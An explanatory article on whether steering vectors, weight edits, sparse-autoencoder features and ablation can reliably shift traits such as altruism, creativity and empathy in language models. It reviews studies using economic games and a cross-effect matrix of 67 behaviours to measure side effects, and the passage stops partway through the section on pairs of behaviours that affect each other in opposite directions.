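# Can targeted changes to a neural network reliably shift traits such as altruism or capability?

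## What can be changed inside a neural network, and what a reliable change would be

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it acquires in training, rather than on rules a programmer writes. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. Developers train them first to predict the next piece of a text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished models have traits in roughly the sense that people do, meaning dispositions that show across many situations, such as generosity, honesty or skill at mathematics.

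Developers would like to adjust such traits one at a time, for instance to make a model more honest without making it worse at arithmetic. They usually try to do this with more training. In recent years researchers have also changed parts of trained networks directly, helped by mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a network. It is much less clear whether they can predict the effects of such changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not automatically make it possible to control that behaviour. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) calls an AI steerable to the extent that simple interventions change its behaviour predictably, and he describes the current technique as often brittle and unreliable.

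### How a transformer works

Nearly all language models are transformers. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. At first, these vectors don't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The mid-sized model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

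Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings in information from the relevant ones. For example, "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby indicate that "bank" means a riverbank (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own measure of relevance. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and reduces the result to the original length. Recalling facts seems to depend heavily on the MLPs.

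Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h₁₃ for the stream after layer 13, layer 14 does the following:

m = h₁₃ + Attention(h₁₃)

h₁₄ = m + MLP(m)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

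Because layers only add to the stream, anything added at layer 14 is still there in later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why steering works, and also why it has many of its side effects, which are unintended changes in other behaviours.

The entries of the matrices are called weights, or parameters. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. The numbers in the stream and inside the layers are called activations, which the network computes afresh for each input and then discards. A concept involves both, since it becomes visible in the activations that the weights produce.

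### Four kinds of intervention

Steering is the least permanent kind of change. While the model runs, a few lines of code add a chosen vector to its activations, usually to the residual stream at one layer. The weights stay the same, so the effect stops when the code stops running.

A direct weight edit changes some of the stored weights by a calculation the researcher chooses, so that a matrix W becomes W + ΔW. The edit then acts on every later input with no extra code. Weight editing and steering overlap. In the standard design, an MLP finishes by adding a fixed vector of weights, its bias, to the stream. Adding a steering vector to that bias is a weight edit, and it has exactly the same effect as adding the vector to the stream directly.

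Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, also changes the weights from W to W + ΔW, but the developer chooses the examples rather than ΔW itself. The training procedure adjusts the weights, often all of them, in whatever way makes the desired answers more probable, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the weights now encode.

A network's architecture is its layout, including which parts it has, how many layers there are, and the order in which tokens pass through them. Engineers can repeat or drop layers, or change the routing, as in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, where a small router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. They can also try to build in modules, parts that each do one job and that they can change or remove without much effect on the rest. Deeper changes to the architecture require training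 the network again from scratch, because weights that fit one layout may not work in another.

The order is rough, and anyone who kept a copy of the original network can go back to it. People often call all four "architectural changes", but strictly only a change of layout is one. A steered, edited or fine-tuned model usually has the same layers in the same order as before. Prompting is not on the list because it changes only the model's input. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting methods by whether they act on a model's input, its internals or its output.

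### Making a steering direction

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some concept or behaviour varies. The standard recipe for finding one is a subtraction. Collect the activations at one layer on examples that show the trait and on examples that do not, average each set, and take the difference:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

To steer, add a multiple of v to the activations h:

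h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a positive α pushes towards the trait while a negative one pushes away from it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common, such as topic or grammar, but leaves any differences besides the trait. If the generous examples are also longer, v will point partly towards length.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, using two open models of seven to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 50 sets of three words, such as petrol, diesel and pump, and had each model write two short stories per set. One prompt asked for an unconventional story and ruled out the obvious plot (filling up a car), and the other asked for a straightforward story. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each story and took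 the difference between the two kinds of story, which gave a candidate direction for creativity at every layer. They kept the direction that shifted their creativity score most, and most consistently, on separate validation examples. It came from layer 16 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They then added this direction at every token the model generated.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews variants of this method. The earliest used a single pair of prompts instead of many, and another changes individual attention heads rather than the whole stream. In all of them, the researcher has to choose a layer and a strength. A strength from one experiment means little in the next because, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out, the typical size of the numbers in the stream varies between layers and between models. An α that changes the signal slightly at one layer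 can overwhelm it at another.

### Sparse autoencoder features and ablation

Unlike subtraction, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to name a trait in advance. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts a vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero entry of z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z, which keeps most entries at zero. Each entry, together with its direction, is an SAE feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model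 answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Researchers dispute whether the network itself computes with these features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

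Ablation removes a component to see what the network does without it. In practice, the researcher replaces the component's output while the model runs, and must choose what to replace it with. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary and need not be a component's neutral state. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference texts, which keeps its usual level and removes only what was specific to the input. Glazer and colleagues applied mean ablation to every attention head and every quarter of an MLP in turn, and identified the ten components whose removal reduced creativity most. When some of those ten were ablated individually, the models answered more trivia questions correctly, and the gains were far larger than ablating 200 random components would explain. An ablation that changes nothing is harder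 to interpret, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and the component may have been one of several doing the same job.

### Superposition, or why one push has many effects

A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, yet language models appear to distinguish far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any moment and the nonlinear steps filter out weak stray signals. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, but one can calculate the overlap between any two given directions.

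Take two directions a and b, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The strength of a concept in the activations h is the projection of h onto its direction, written a·h or b·h; call this its reading. Now steer with a push of 5 along a:

reading of a: a·(h + 5a) = a·h + 5

reading of b: b·(h + 5a) = b·h + 5 × 0.3 = b·h + 1.5

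The reading for b rose by 1.5 even though nobody changed b directly. With a cosine of −0.3, it would have fallen by the same amount. Directions that overlap also affect each other's readings without any steering. Levine spaces five directions evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, and activates two neighbours at strength 1. Each then has a reading of 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds 0.31.

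Real models have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are many more of them. If a million directions share 4,096 dimensions, a lower bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues implies a typical overlap of at least about 0.016, however the directions are arranged. A push of 5 along one direction would then shift the typical reading along another by at least about 0.08. One shift of that size is harmless, but a million at once may not be, and the overlaps are unlikely to be equal in size. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap from structural overlap, which arises where concepts share dimensions because they are related in the data.

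The directions for some traits overlap heavily. Glazer and colleagues built a second direction, for hallucination, by subtracting activations on correctly answered trivia questions from activations on wrongly answered ones. Its cosine with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, whereas an unrelated direction, for positive sentiment in film reviews, showed no positive alignment with either direction. If the directions have unit length, moving Qwen's activations by 5 towards creativity therefore raises the hallucination reading by 3.7. Steering towards creativity also made the stories more surprising and the trivia answers less accurate, and steering away did the reverse.

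A change in a reading does not determine the change in behaviour, because later layers transform the shifted stream nonlinearly and can magnify a small change or wipe out a large one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that similarity between directions explains at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affects another. There is good reason to expect side effects when directions overlap, but the overlap poorly predicts which ones will appear.

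### Test scores and traits

Researchers measure creativity and honesty indirectly, through scores that can change for reasons that have little to do with the trait. The main creativity score in Glazer and colleagues' experiments is the average difference in meaning between consecutive sentences of a very short story. Earlier work found that this score agrees well with expert judgements, but a story made of unrelated sentences would presumably score well too. Their measure of hallucination is the share of wrong short answers to factual questions, where an answer has to match a reference exactly. This measure is precise, but it doesn't cover invented details in a long essay. They checked that their ablations neither shortened the answers nor made the text noticeably less fluent, which rules out two less interesting explanations for a change in the scores.

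Si and colleagues note that one data set for "safety" may test for harmful content and another for copyright violations, so two methods that both improve safety may have improved different things. A model may also have a latent ability, something it can already do but does not show under ordinary use. An intervention that raises its maths score may therefore have only revealed a skill the model already had.

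A score is therefore indirect evidence of a trait. The evidence is stronger when scores on several tests with different weaknesses change together.

### Five questions about reliability

Whether an intervention shifts a trait reliably comes down to five questions.

1. Does the target behaviour move? It should move by more than it would under an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. That is the reason for controls such as Glazer and colleagues' random components, or the random vectors of matching length in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026).

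2. Does the move carry over to new situations? With enough choices of layer and strength, a researcher can usually find a setting that does well on one test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* guards against this by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before testing any new answer format. Glazer and colleagues tried their story-based direction on two tests with no stories in them, one about unusual uses for objects and one about naming unrelated words. Steering away from creativity lowered the scores on both tests in both models.

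3. What else moves? An absence of reported side effects often means that nobody looked. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on changing model behaviour without training, and found that the papers rarely analysed side effects such as refusing harmless requests.

4. Could anyone have predicted the size and the sign of the changes beforehand? It is much easier to explain a result once it is in. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a network's internals on six levels. Near the bottom is the finding that the activations carry some piece of information, and at the top is an account that correctly predicts results it was not fitted to. Control in Levine's sense needs something close to the top level, at least for the behaviours that matter.

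5. Does it repeat across models and runs? Training the same design twice from different random starting weights can produce different internals, so a vector from one network generally has no meaning in another. What might transfer is the recipe. Glazer and colleagues' recipe gave similar results in Qwen and Llama, but those are two models of nearly the same size, and wider testing is not the norm: only around half of the methods in Si and colleagues' review had a trial on any model with 12 billion weights or more.

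## Making a language model more generous in economic games

Generosity is a convenient trait to try to change because economists already have a simple way to measure it. In the Dictator Game, which dates from the 1980s, one player receives a sum of money, say $100, and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so economists usually read any gift as a sign of altruism.

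In the Ultimatum Game, by contrast, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so even a selfish first player has a reason to offer a decent share. The Dictator Game removes that reason, but motives other than altruism remain. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how closely models match human choices, uses the game to test altruism and lists fairness norms and self-image as rival explanations for giving. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory that people give because they find it psychologically uncomfortable to break the rule of an equal split.

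There are two more possible explanations when the player is a language model. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the open models they tested split the money almost evenly. They point out that training rewards answers people approve of, such as an even split. The recent models' written reasoning also showed familiarity with the research literature on these games. When Cook and colleagues hid the social context, for instance by presenting the division as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

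### Finding features for generosity

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal source of generous behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used published sparse autoencoders with about 8.4 million features across the model's 32 layers.

Zhang and colleagues began with two prompts that differ in one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Both prompts instruct it to divide $100 with another player and to answer with a whole number only. The researchers averaged the amounts in the model's ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, rather than sampling many answers. A model that put 80% on "50" and 20% on "0" would count as giving 40%.

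With neither "generous" nor "selfish" in the prompt, the model gave 46.4%, far above the human average of about 28%. Adding "generous" raised this to 49.1%, and adding "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. "Selfish" accounts for more than 24 of the 27 points between the two prompts.

The next step was a subtraction at each layer, using the activations at the last token of the prompt:

δ = h(generous prompt) − h(selfish prompt)

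Each SAE feature has a direction d of length 1, and its attribution score is the projection of the difference onto that direction:

A = δ · d

A large positive score means that the word "generous" moves the activations along the feature's direction, and a large negative score means that "selfish" does. Because feature directions overlap, a feature can also score highly when the activations are really changing along a different, nearby direction.

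One pair of prompts could easily turn up features that respond to a particular word or amount, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation on eight variants. These used budgets of $20, $70 and $128, adjectives such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and small changes in how the prompt describes the transfer. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score had the same sign in all of them. Of these, they took the 2,048 with the largest average scores, ignoring sign. These candidates make up 0.024% of all features and are most common around layer 20. The screen is sensible, but it cannot remove features related to playing an assigned character or to dividing money in general, because every variant is still a Dictator Game with a character description at the top.

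They then sorted the candidates using a distinction from psychology between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They ran the model on 30 questions from each of six benchmarks. Three benchmarks require quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and three require several steps, such as solving school maths problems. After removing features that were rarely active on any benchmark, they had 983 left. They ranked these features by how much more often each was active on the multi-step questions than on the quick ones, and labelled the top third (328 features) System 2 and the bottom third (327) System 1. The labels are based on which questions activate a feature, and Zhang and colleagues caution against reading human-like thought into them.

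### Swapping features between the two prompts

This evidence is only correlational so far, so Zhang and colleagues tested for causes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the generous prompt and replaced only the chosen features' values with those from the selfish prompt. If the word affects giving through these features, the model should then give less.

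| Features overwritten | Number | Mean giving | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.1% | – |
| All candidates | 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 together | 655 | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| System 2 only | 328 | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| System 1 only | 327 | 48.1% | −1.0 |
| Random unlabelled candidates | 327 | 48.6% | −0.5 |

Giving fell, and patching 655 features reduced it as much as patching all 2,048. Patching in the opposite direction, from generous into selfish, gave qualitatively similar results. But even the full set closed only about two-thirds of the 27-point gap, so the rest of the word's effect must reach the answer some other way.

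The two labelled groups also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Changing the System 2 features alone lowers giving by 10.3 points and changing the System 1 features alone lowers it by 1.0, a total of 11.3, but changing both lowers it by 18.8. Adding the separate results would therefore miss 40% of the combined effect. The System 1 features evidently matter a good deal once the System 2 features have changed, even though they have little effect alone.

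The sorting placed a feature among the 655 only if it was active on a fair share of questions in at least one benchmark on a subject such as film reviews, maths or logic. The other 1,393 include every candidate that was rarely active on those benchmarks, and overwriting them changed little. The features that control giving therefore seem to be ones the model also uses for other tasks, which is a reason to expect side effects from changing them.

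Two further results suggest that the 655 features represent something closer to the choice of an amount than to sympathy for the other player. Zhang and colleagues projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to see which output tokens it makes more likely. One feature in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0". Others promote words for feelings, such as "sad" or "happy". Patching the features for strategies like splitting or keeping substantially changed how much the model gave, while patching the features for feelings had almost no effect.

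### Steering under a neutral prompt

Zhang and colleagues combined the differences in the features' activations between the two prompts into a steering vector. They added multiples of this vector while the model played with the neutral prompt, which mentions neither generosity nor selfishness. The model gave more as the steering strength increased across the five plotted values, from −3 to 3. Negative strengths made it more likely to give nothing, while positive strengths concentrated probability on an even split.

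They then applied the same vector to games that had not been used to make it. In the Trust Game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of the money, compared with 43.2% at a steering strength of 1 and 2.8% at −1. In the Public Goods Game, four players each choose how much of $20 to put into a common pot, and each receives an amount equal to half the pot. Generous steering raised contributions in this game and offers in the Ultimatum Game, while selfish steering lowered both. This is the strongest result in the study, because a vector that merely reproduced one prompt's answers would be unlikely to work in games with different rules and amounts.

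Altruism is harder to define in another role they tested, the second player in the Ultimatum Game, who names the smallest acceptable offer. Insisting on a higher minimum fits a preference for even splits, but rejecting a low offer leaves both players with nothing, which is hard to call generous. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same role to measure altruism and counts accepting low offers as the altruistic choice. If steering raised the minimum, a researcher interested in fairness could call it a success, but by this measure the model would have become less altruistic.

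Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the vector simply pushes numbers up or down, using three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs $2, but it costs $1. Steering barely changed the model's answers to the three questions. That rules out a crude effect on all numbers, but the check is limited because each question has a single correct answer, which the model may already be fairly sure of, and none involves dividing anything.

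The appendix adds two more demanding tasks. In one, the model decides how much of $100 to put into an asset that is equally likely to double in value or become worthless. In the other, it decides how much to invest for a year at 10% interest. Zhang and colleagues plot the answers with and without steering, and relate them to evidence that people's social, risk and time preferences are correlated. But nobody else gains or loses in either task, so any change in the answers is a side effect of a vector meant for altruism. Such a change could equally mean that the vector partly concerns how to divide $100, whoever receives the money.

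### An altruism vector that worked in one direction

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, studied the same trait without sparse autoencoders. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, with a persona vector, which is a steering direction made by contrasting a model's replies under opposite instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters like charity and helping colleagues, and Qwen answered each one under five instructions to put others first and five to put itself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs where the ratings matched the instructions. They then computed the direction with the usual subtraction of averages and applied it at layer 20 of 28.

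In the Dictator Game, Qwen gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. The dilemmas contain no economic games, so this increase is evidence that the direction carries over to new situations.

Steering toward selfishness worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish as the steering strength fell to −2, but below that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, negative steering kept reducing giving down to a strength of −3.

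The starting points explain only some of the difference. Llama began near an even split, so its giving had more room to fall than Qwen's, which could drop by at most $15. But Llama began nearly as low in the Trust Game, at 16.4%, and negative steering still reduced its giving to 2.8%.

The vectors probably differ too. In Llama, the word "selfish" changed the model's behaviour a great deal and "generous" hardly changed it, so the difference between the two prompts probably reflects mostly the effect of "selfish". Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Its answers with no instruction were much like its answers under selfish instructions, both in the ratings and in their projection onto the vector. Qwen's vector would then mainly represent the change from ordinary to altruistic answers, and subtracting it from an ordinary state would not necessarily make the model selfish. Sun and Zhang similarly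 suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions rather than at opposite ends of one.

Neither explanation accounts for offers rising under strong negative steering. The rise may instead come from incoherent answers. Sun and Zhang report that answers become less coherent at large strengths in both directions, with occasional switches into Chinese and conclusions that don't match the reasoning. If answers start to scatter between $0 and $100, an average that began at $15 will go up regardless of any change in the model's generosity. The two studies also used different models, layers and answer formats, and neither tried the other's method on its own model, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes.

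### When the words and the choices disagree

Zhang and colleagues allowed their model to output only a number. Sun and Zhang also asked for a short justification, and found that it often changed along with the number, but not always to the same degree. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" showed the opposite pattern. In the Apology Game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. As the strength went from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only half.

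A forgiveness vector made in the same way produced a sharper split between what the model wrote and how much money it sent. In one version of the Trust Game, the other player had previously kept everything. With more steering, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence and the ratings for forgiveness rose, but it sent less money, typically around $30, which it described as a measured sign of trust. The unsteered model wrote more about the partner's difficulties and the possible profit, and it invested more.

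A developer who judged the steering by the text alone would have concluded that it worked. The ratings are especially weak evidence here because the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, both selected the examples for the vector and rated the results. In a game, a developer can at least compare the text with how much money the model gives, but most uses of a language model offer no such check.

### Steering a social variable, and injecting empathy

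Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried something more ambitious, which was to control how one particular fact about a player affects giving. Ma used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct again and ran 1,000 Dictator Games, varying at random the player's gender and age, whether the instructions spoke of giving or taking, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. Averaging and subtracting gave a vector for each variable, for example from "male" to "female". Ma then removed from each vector the part that overlaps with the others. For two vectors v₁ and v₂ the corrected version of v₁ is:

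v₁ − [(v₁·v₂) / (v₂·v₂)] v₂

Before steering, Ma projected the corrected vector onto a decision vector, the difference in activations between games where the model gave $10 and games where it gave nothing. Ma then added only this projection to the model's activations. The experiment covered every combination of 31 layers and 61 strengths, 1,891 in total, with 1,000 games each. For each combination, Ma used a regression coefficient to measure how much a female persona raises the chance of giving anything.

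The coefficient was statistically significant in 320 combinations, or 17%. It was positive in 315 of these, even though half of the steering was meant to push away from "female". Its correlation with the steering strength was below 0.05 in absolute value. Ma interprets this as a sign of complex interactions inside the model, but argues that one can still choose a combination that produces the desired effect.

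A simpler explanation is that the projection leaves only a push along the decision vector, which is the same for male and female players. That push should make both more generous or both less generous, and there is no obvious reason why it should change the difference between them. The correction for overlap also no longer serves a purpose, because after the projection the vectors for gender, age and meeting all lie on the same line.

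The number of significant results is about what one would expect if steering had no effect on the gender difference. In the unsteered games, the coefficient was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. If 0.21 is the true value, then by a rough calculation about one in five repetitions of the unsteered experiment would reach significance by chance, nearly all with a positive sign. In that case, choosing the combination with the best result, as Ma suggests, would mostly select for chance variation.

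Empathy is a related trait, but it appears in conversation and cannot be measured by how much money a model gives. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) first looked for where empathy originates in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model unfinished exchanges, such as one speaker reporting that floods had destroyed whole villages and the other beginning "That's", and compared a sympathetic completion ("devastating") with a callous one ("fine"). Patching activations between the two pointed to layers 2 and 3 and the last 15 tokens of the prompt. They then added a vector there, made by subtracting activations for neutral replies from those for supportive ones.

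Human raters gave the steered single replies an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the unsteered model and 2.20 for a model given written instructions to be supportive. Adding the vector at every layer and every token scored 2.76, which Chebrolu and colleagues take as evidence that location is what matters. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because this is also a far larger intervention.

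The effect was much less clear in longer conversations. The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78 with steering, but it was also about 0.78 in conversations without steering, so the vector can't have caused the rise. The automatic empathy score fell very slightly. Some steered replies were warm but ignored the situation. When one speaker answered that they were sledding with their roommates, the model congratulated them on having grown into an amazing person.

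### From giving to generosity

These experiments leave it unclear whether steering can make a model more generous than fair. Llama already gives 46.4% in Zhang and colleagues' version of the game, and "generous" adds less than three points. Positive steering clusters the answers at 50%, although a very generous player could give 70% or everything. On this evidence, the vector makes the model less selfish or more even-handed, depending on the sign. Sun and Zhang's $55 is only just past the middle.

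Changing the price of giving could help separate these readings. Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the Dictator Game in which each dollar given up is worth $4 to the other player, or only 25 cents. Equal payoffs require giving up $20 in the first version and $80 in the second. A vector for fairness should move the model towards those amounts, while a vector for the answer "half" should move it towards $50 in both. They report a more prosocial shift in both versions, but the averages they highlight are from the Trust Game, where investing can have a selfish motive because the partner may send money back. Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting altruism from others, and it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did. Higher investment could therefore come from optimism about the partner as well as generosity.

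Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues took the vector at the last token before a numerical answer, from prompts that tell the model which character to play. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested directions taken at that point in four models, including the same Llama. The researchers built a direction from multiple-choice questions about social norms and then reassigned the answer letters. The direction pushed the models more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning, and a component with 15.4% of its squared length carried 96.3% of this effect. On another data set, the push towards the old meaning was stronger. Zhang and colleagues' screen gives some protection against this problem because it varies the budget, and half of $20 is a different number from half of $128. However, the screen does not vary whether a character word is present, and their features for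 "split" and "zero" are still close to the output.

Fan and colleagues avoided character words by training a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to distinguish games in which the model accepted an offer from games in which it refused. They labelled acceptance "high altruism". But the model mostly accepts large offers and refuses small ones, so the probe could do well just by detecting good offers. Steering along the probe's direction might therefore make the model respond to a poor offer as if it were better, without making the model more altruistic.

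The models are also small and may not always understand the game. Ma asked the model to work out what each player would have at the end, and it was right in only 571 of 1,000 unsteered games. In 35% of those 571 games it gave nothing, and in the other 65% it gave half, for an average of about a third. The same Llama model gave 46.4% under Zhang and colleagues' wording. If the baseline changes this much with the prompt, a change measured under one prompt is an unreliable guide to the change under another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes testing models under many neutral rewordings of the game for this reason, and a steering study could test its vectors the same way.

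Larger models have been tested less. Fan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost nine times as many weights, and had their clearest success with risk. The model chose between a sure 50 tokens and a coin flip for a prize. Using the probe, they could set the prize at which it switched to the gamble anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. This control was predictable, though they showed it only in the task they had used to calibrate the steering strength. Altruism was harder to control. The unsteered model accepted Ultimatum offers above roughly 30 tokens, and the probe could move that threshold between 30 and 60. Worked examples in the prompt moved it between about 10 and 40. Fan and colleagues count accepting lower offers as altruistic, so prompting increased altruism more than steering did.

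Cook and colleagues also steered models, most of them with 7 to 27 billion weights, in Dictator-style games and reliably made them keep more of the money. They had less success in a simulated job search, where the model has to accept or reject a series of offers over time rather than divide money once.

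## Steering one behaviour and measuring the effect on 66 others

The tests of the altruism vectors covered a few games and a handful of other questions, so they did not measure most of what the vectors might have changed. Ong and colleagues looked for side effects much more systematically, using a list of 67 behaviours such as giving examples, showing empathy, refusing borderline requests and writing punchy advertising copy. They steered three models along a direction for each behaviour in turn and scored the answers on all 67. They recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix, with one row for each behaviour steered and one column for each behaviour measured. They then tried to forecast the side effects without steering.

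### Computing one entry of the matrix

Ong and colleagues steered three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 4, 12 and 7 billion weights. For each behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and computed the usual difference between the two sets' average activations at a layer near the middle of the model. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation vector's length, so a strength of 0.02 means adding a vector 2% as long.

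A behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear, and a request to fix some code gives a model little occasion for empathy. The experiment therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text did not degenerate, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it. They generated four answers to every prompt at every strength, or about 128,000 per model. An independent judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

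Each entry in the matrix is the slope of a line. For one prompt, with α for the strength, ᾱ for the average strength and s for the judge's score, the slope is:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the strengths are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is then 0.02 / 0.004 = 5 points per unit of strength. The entry is the average slope over all 96 prompts. The range in this example is 0.08 wide, so going from one end to the other raises the score by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points. Ong and colleagues report effects as the change across the whole range because the usable range differs between behaviours.

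The largest usable strength differs even more between models. Depending on the behaviour, it was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. These strengths are corrected for the size of the activations, but a strength that works in one model is still a poor guide to the right strength for another.

### What else moved

A behaviour counted as steerable if its own score moved significantly in the intended direction on at least one set of prompts and never moved significantly in the opposite direction. By this test, Ong and colleagues could steer 52 of the 67 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They kept the others as columns in the matrix, since steering another behaviour might still change them.

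| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable behaviours, of 67 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Possible side effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Pairs with effects of opposite sign | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Side effects were therefore common. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest exceeded a full point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its refusals more clearly also raised its initiative, the tendency to offer unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points across the range. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so arbitrary disturbances do not explain these effects.

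A single axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the matrix's variance. At the elaborate end, models give more examples, build up explanations step by step and take more initiative, while at the terse end they answer only the question. Vectors made for very different purposes therefore often also make answers more or less elaborate.

Ong and colleagues found that answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, so any tendency of the judge to give longer answers higher scores on many behaviours would explain only a small part of it. The strongest pattern in scores for unsteered answers also accounted for no more than 10% of the variance, so the axis is mostly a product of steering. However, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers subtracted the axis, and in the Gemma models it accounted for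 less than half of the effects on core safety behaviours.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

Some pairs of behaviours affect each other in opposite directions when steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. A stricter test of each pair confirmed nearly all of these opposite effects.

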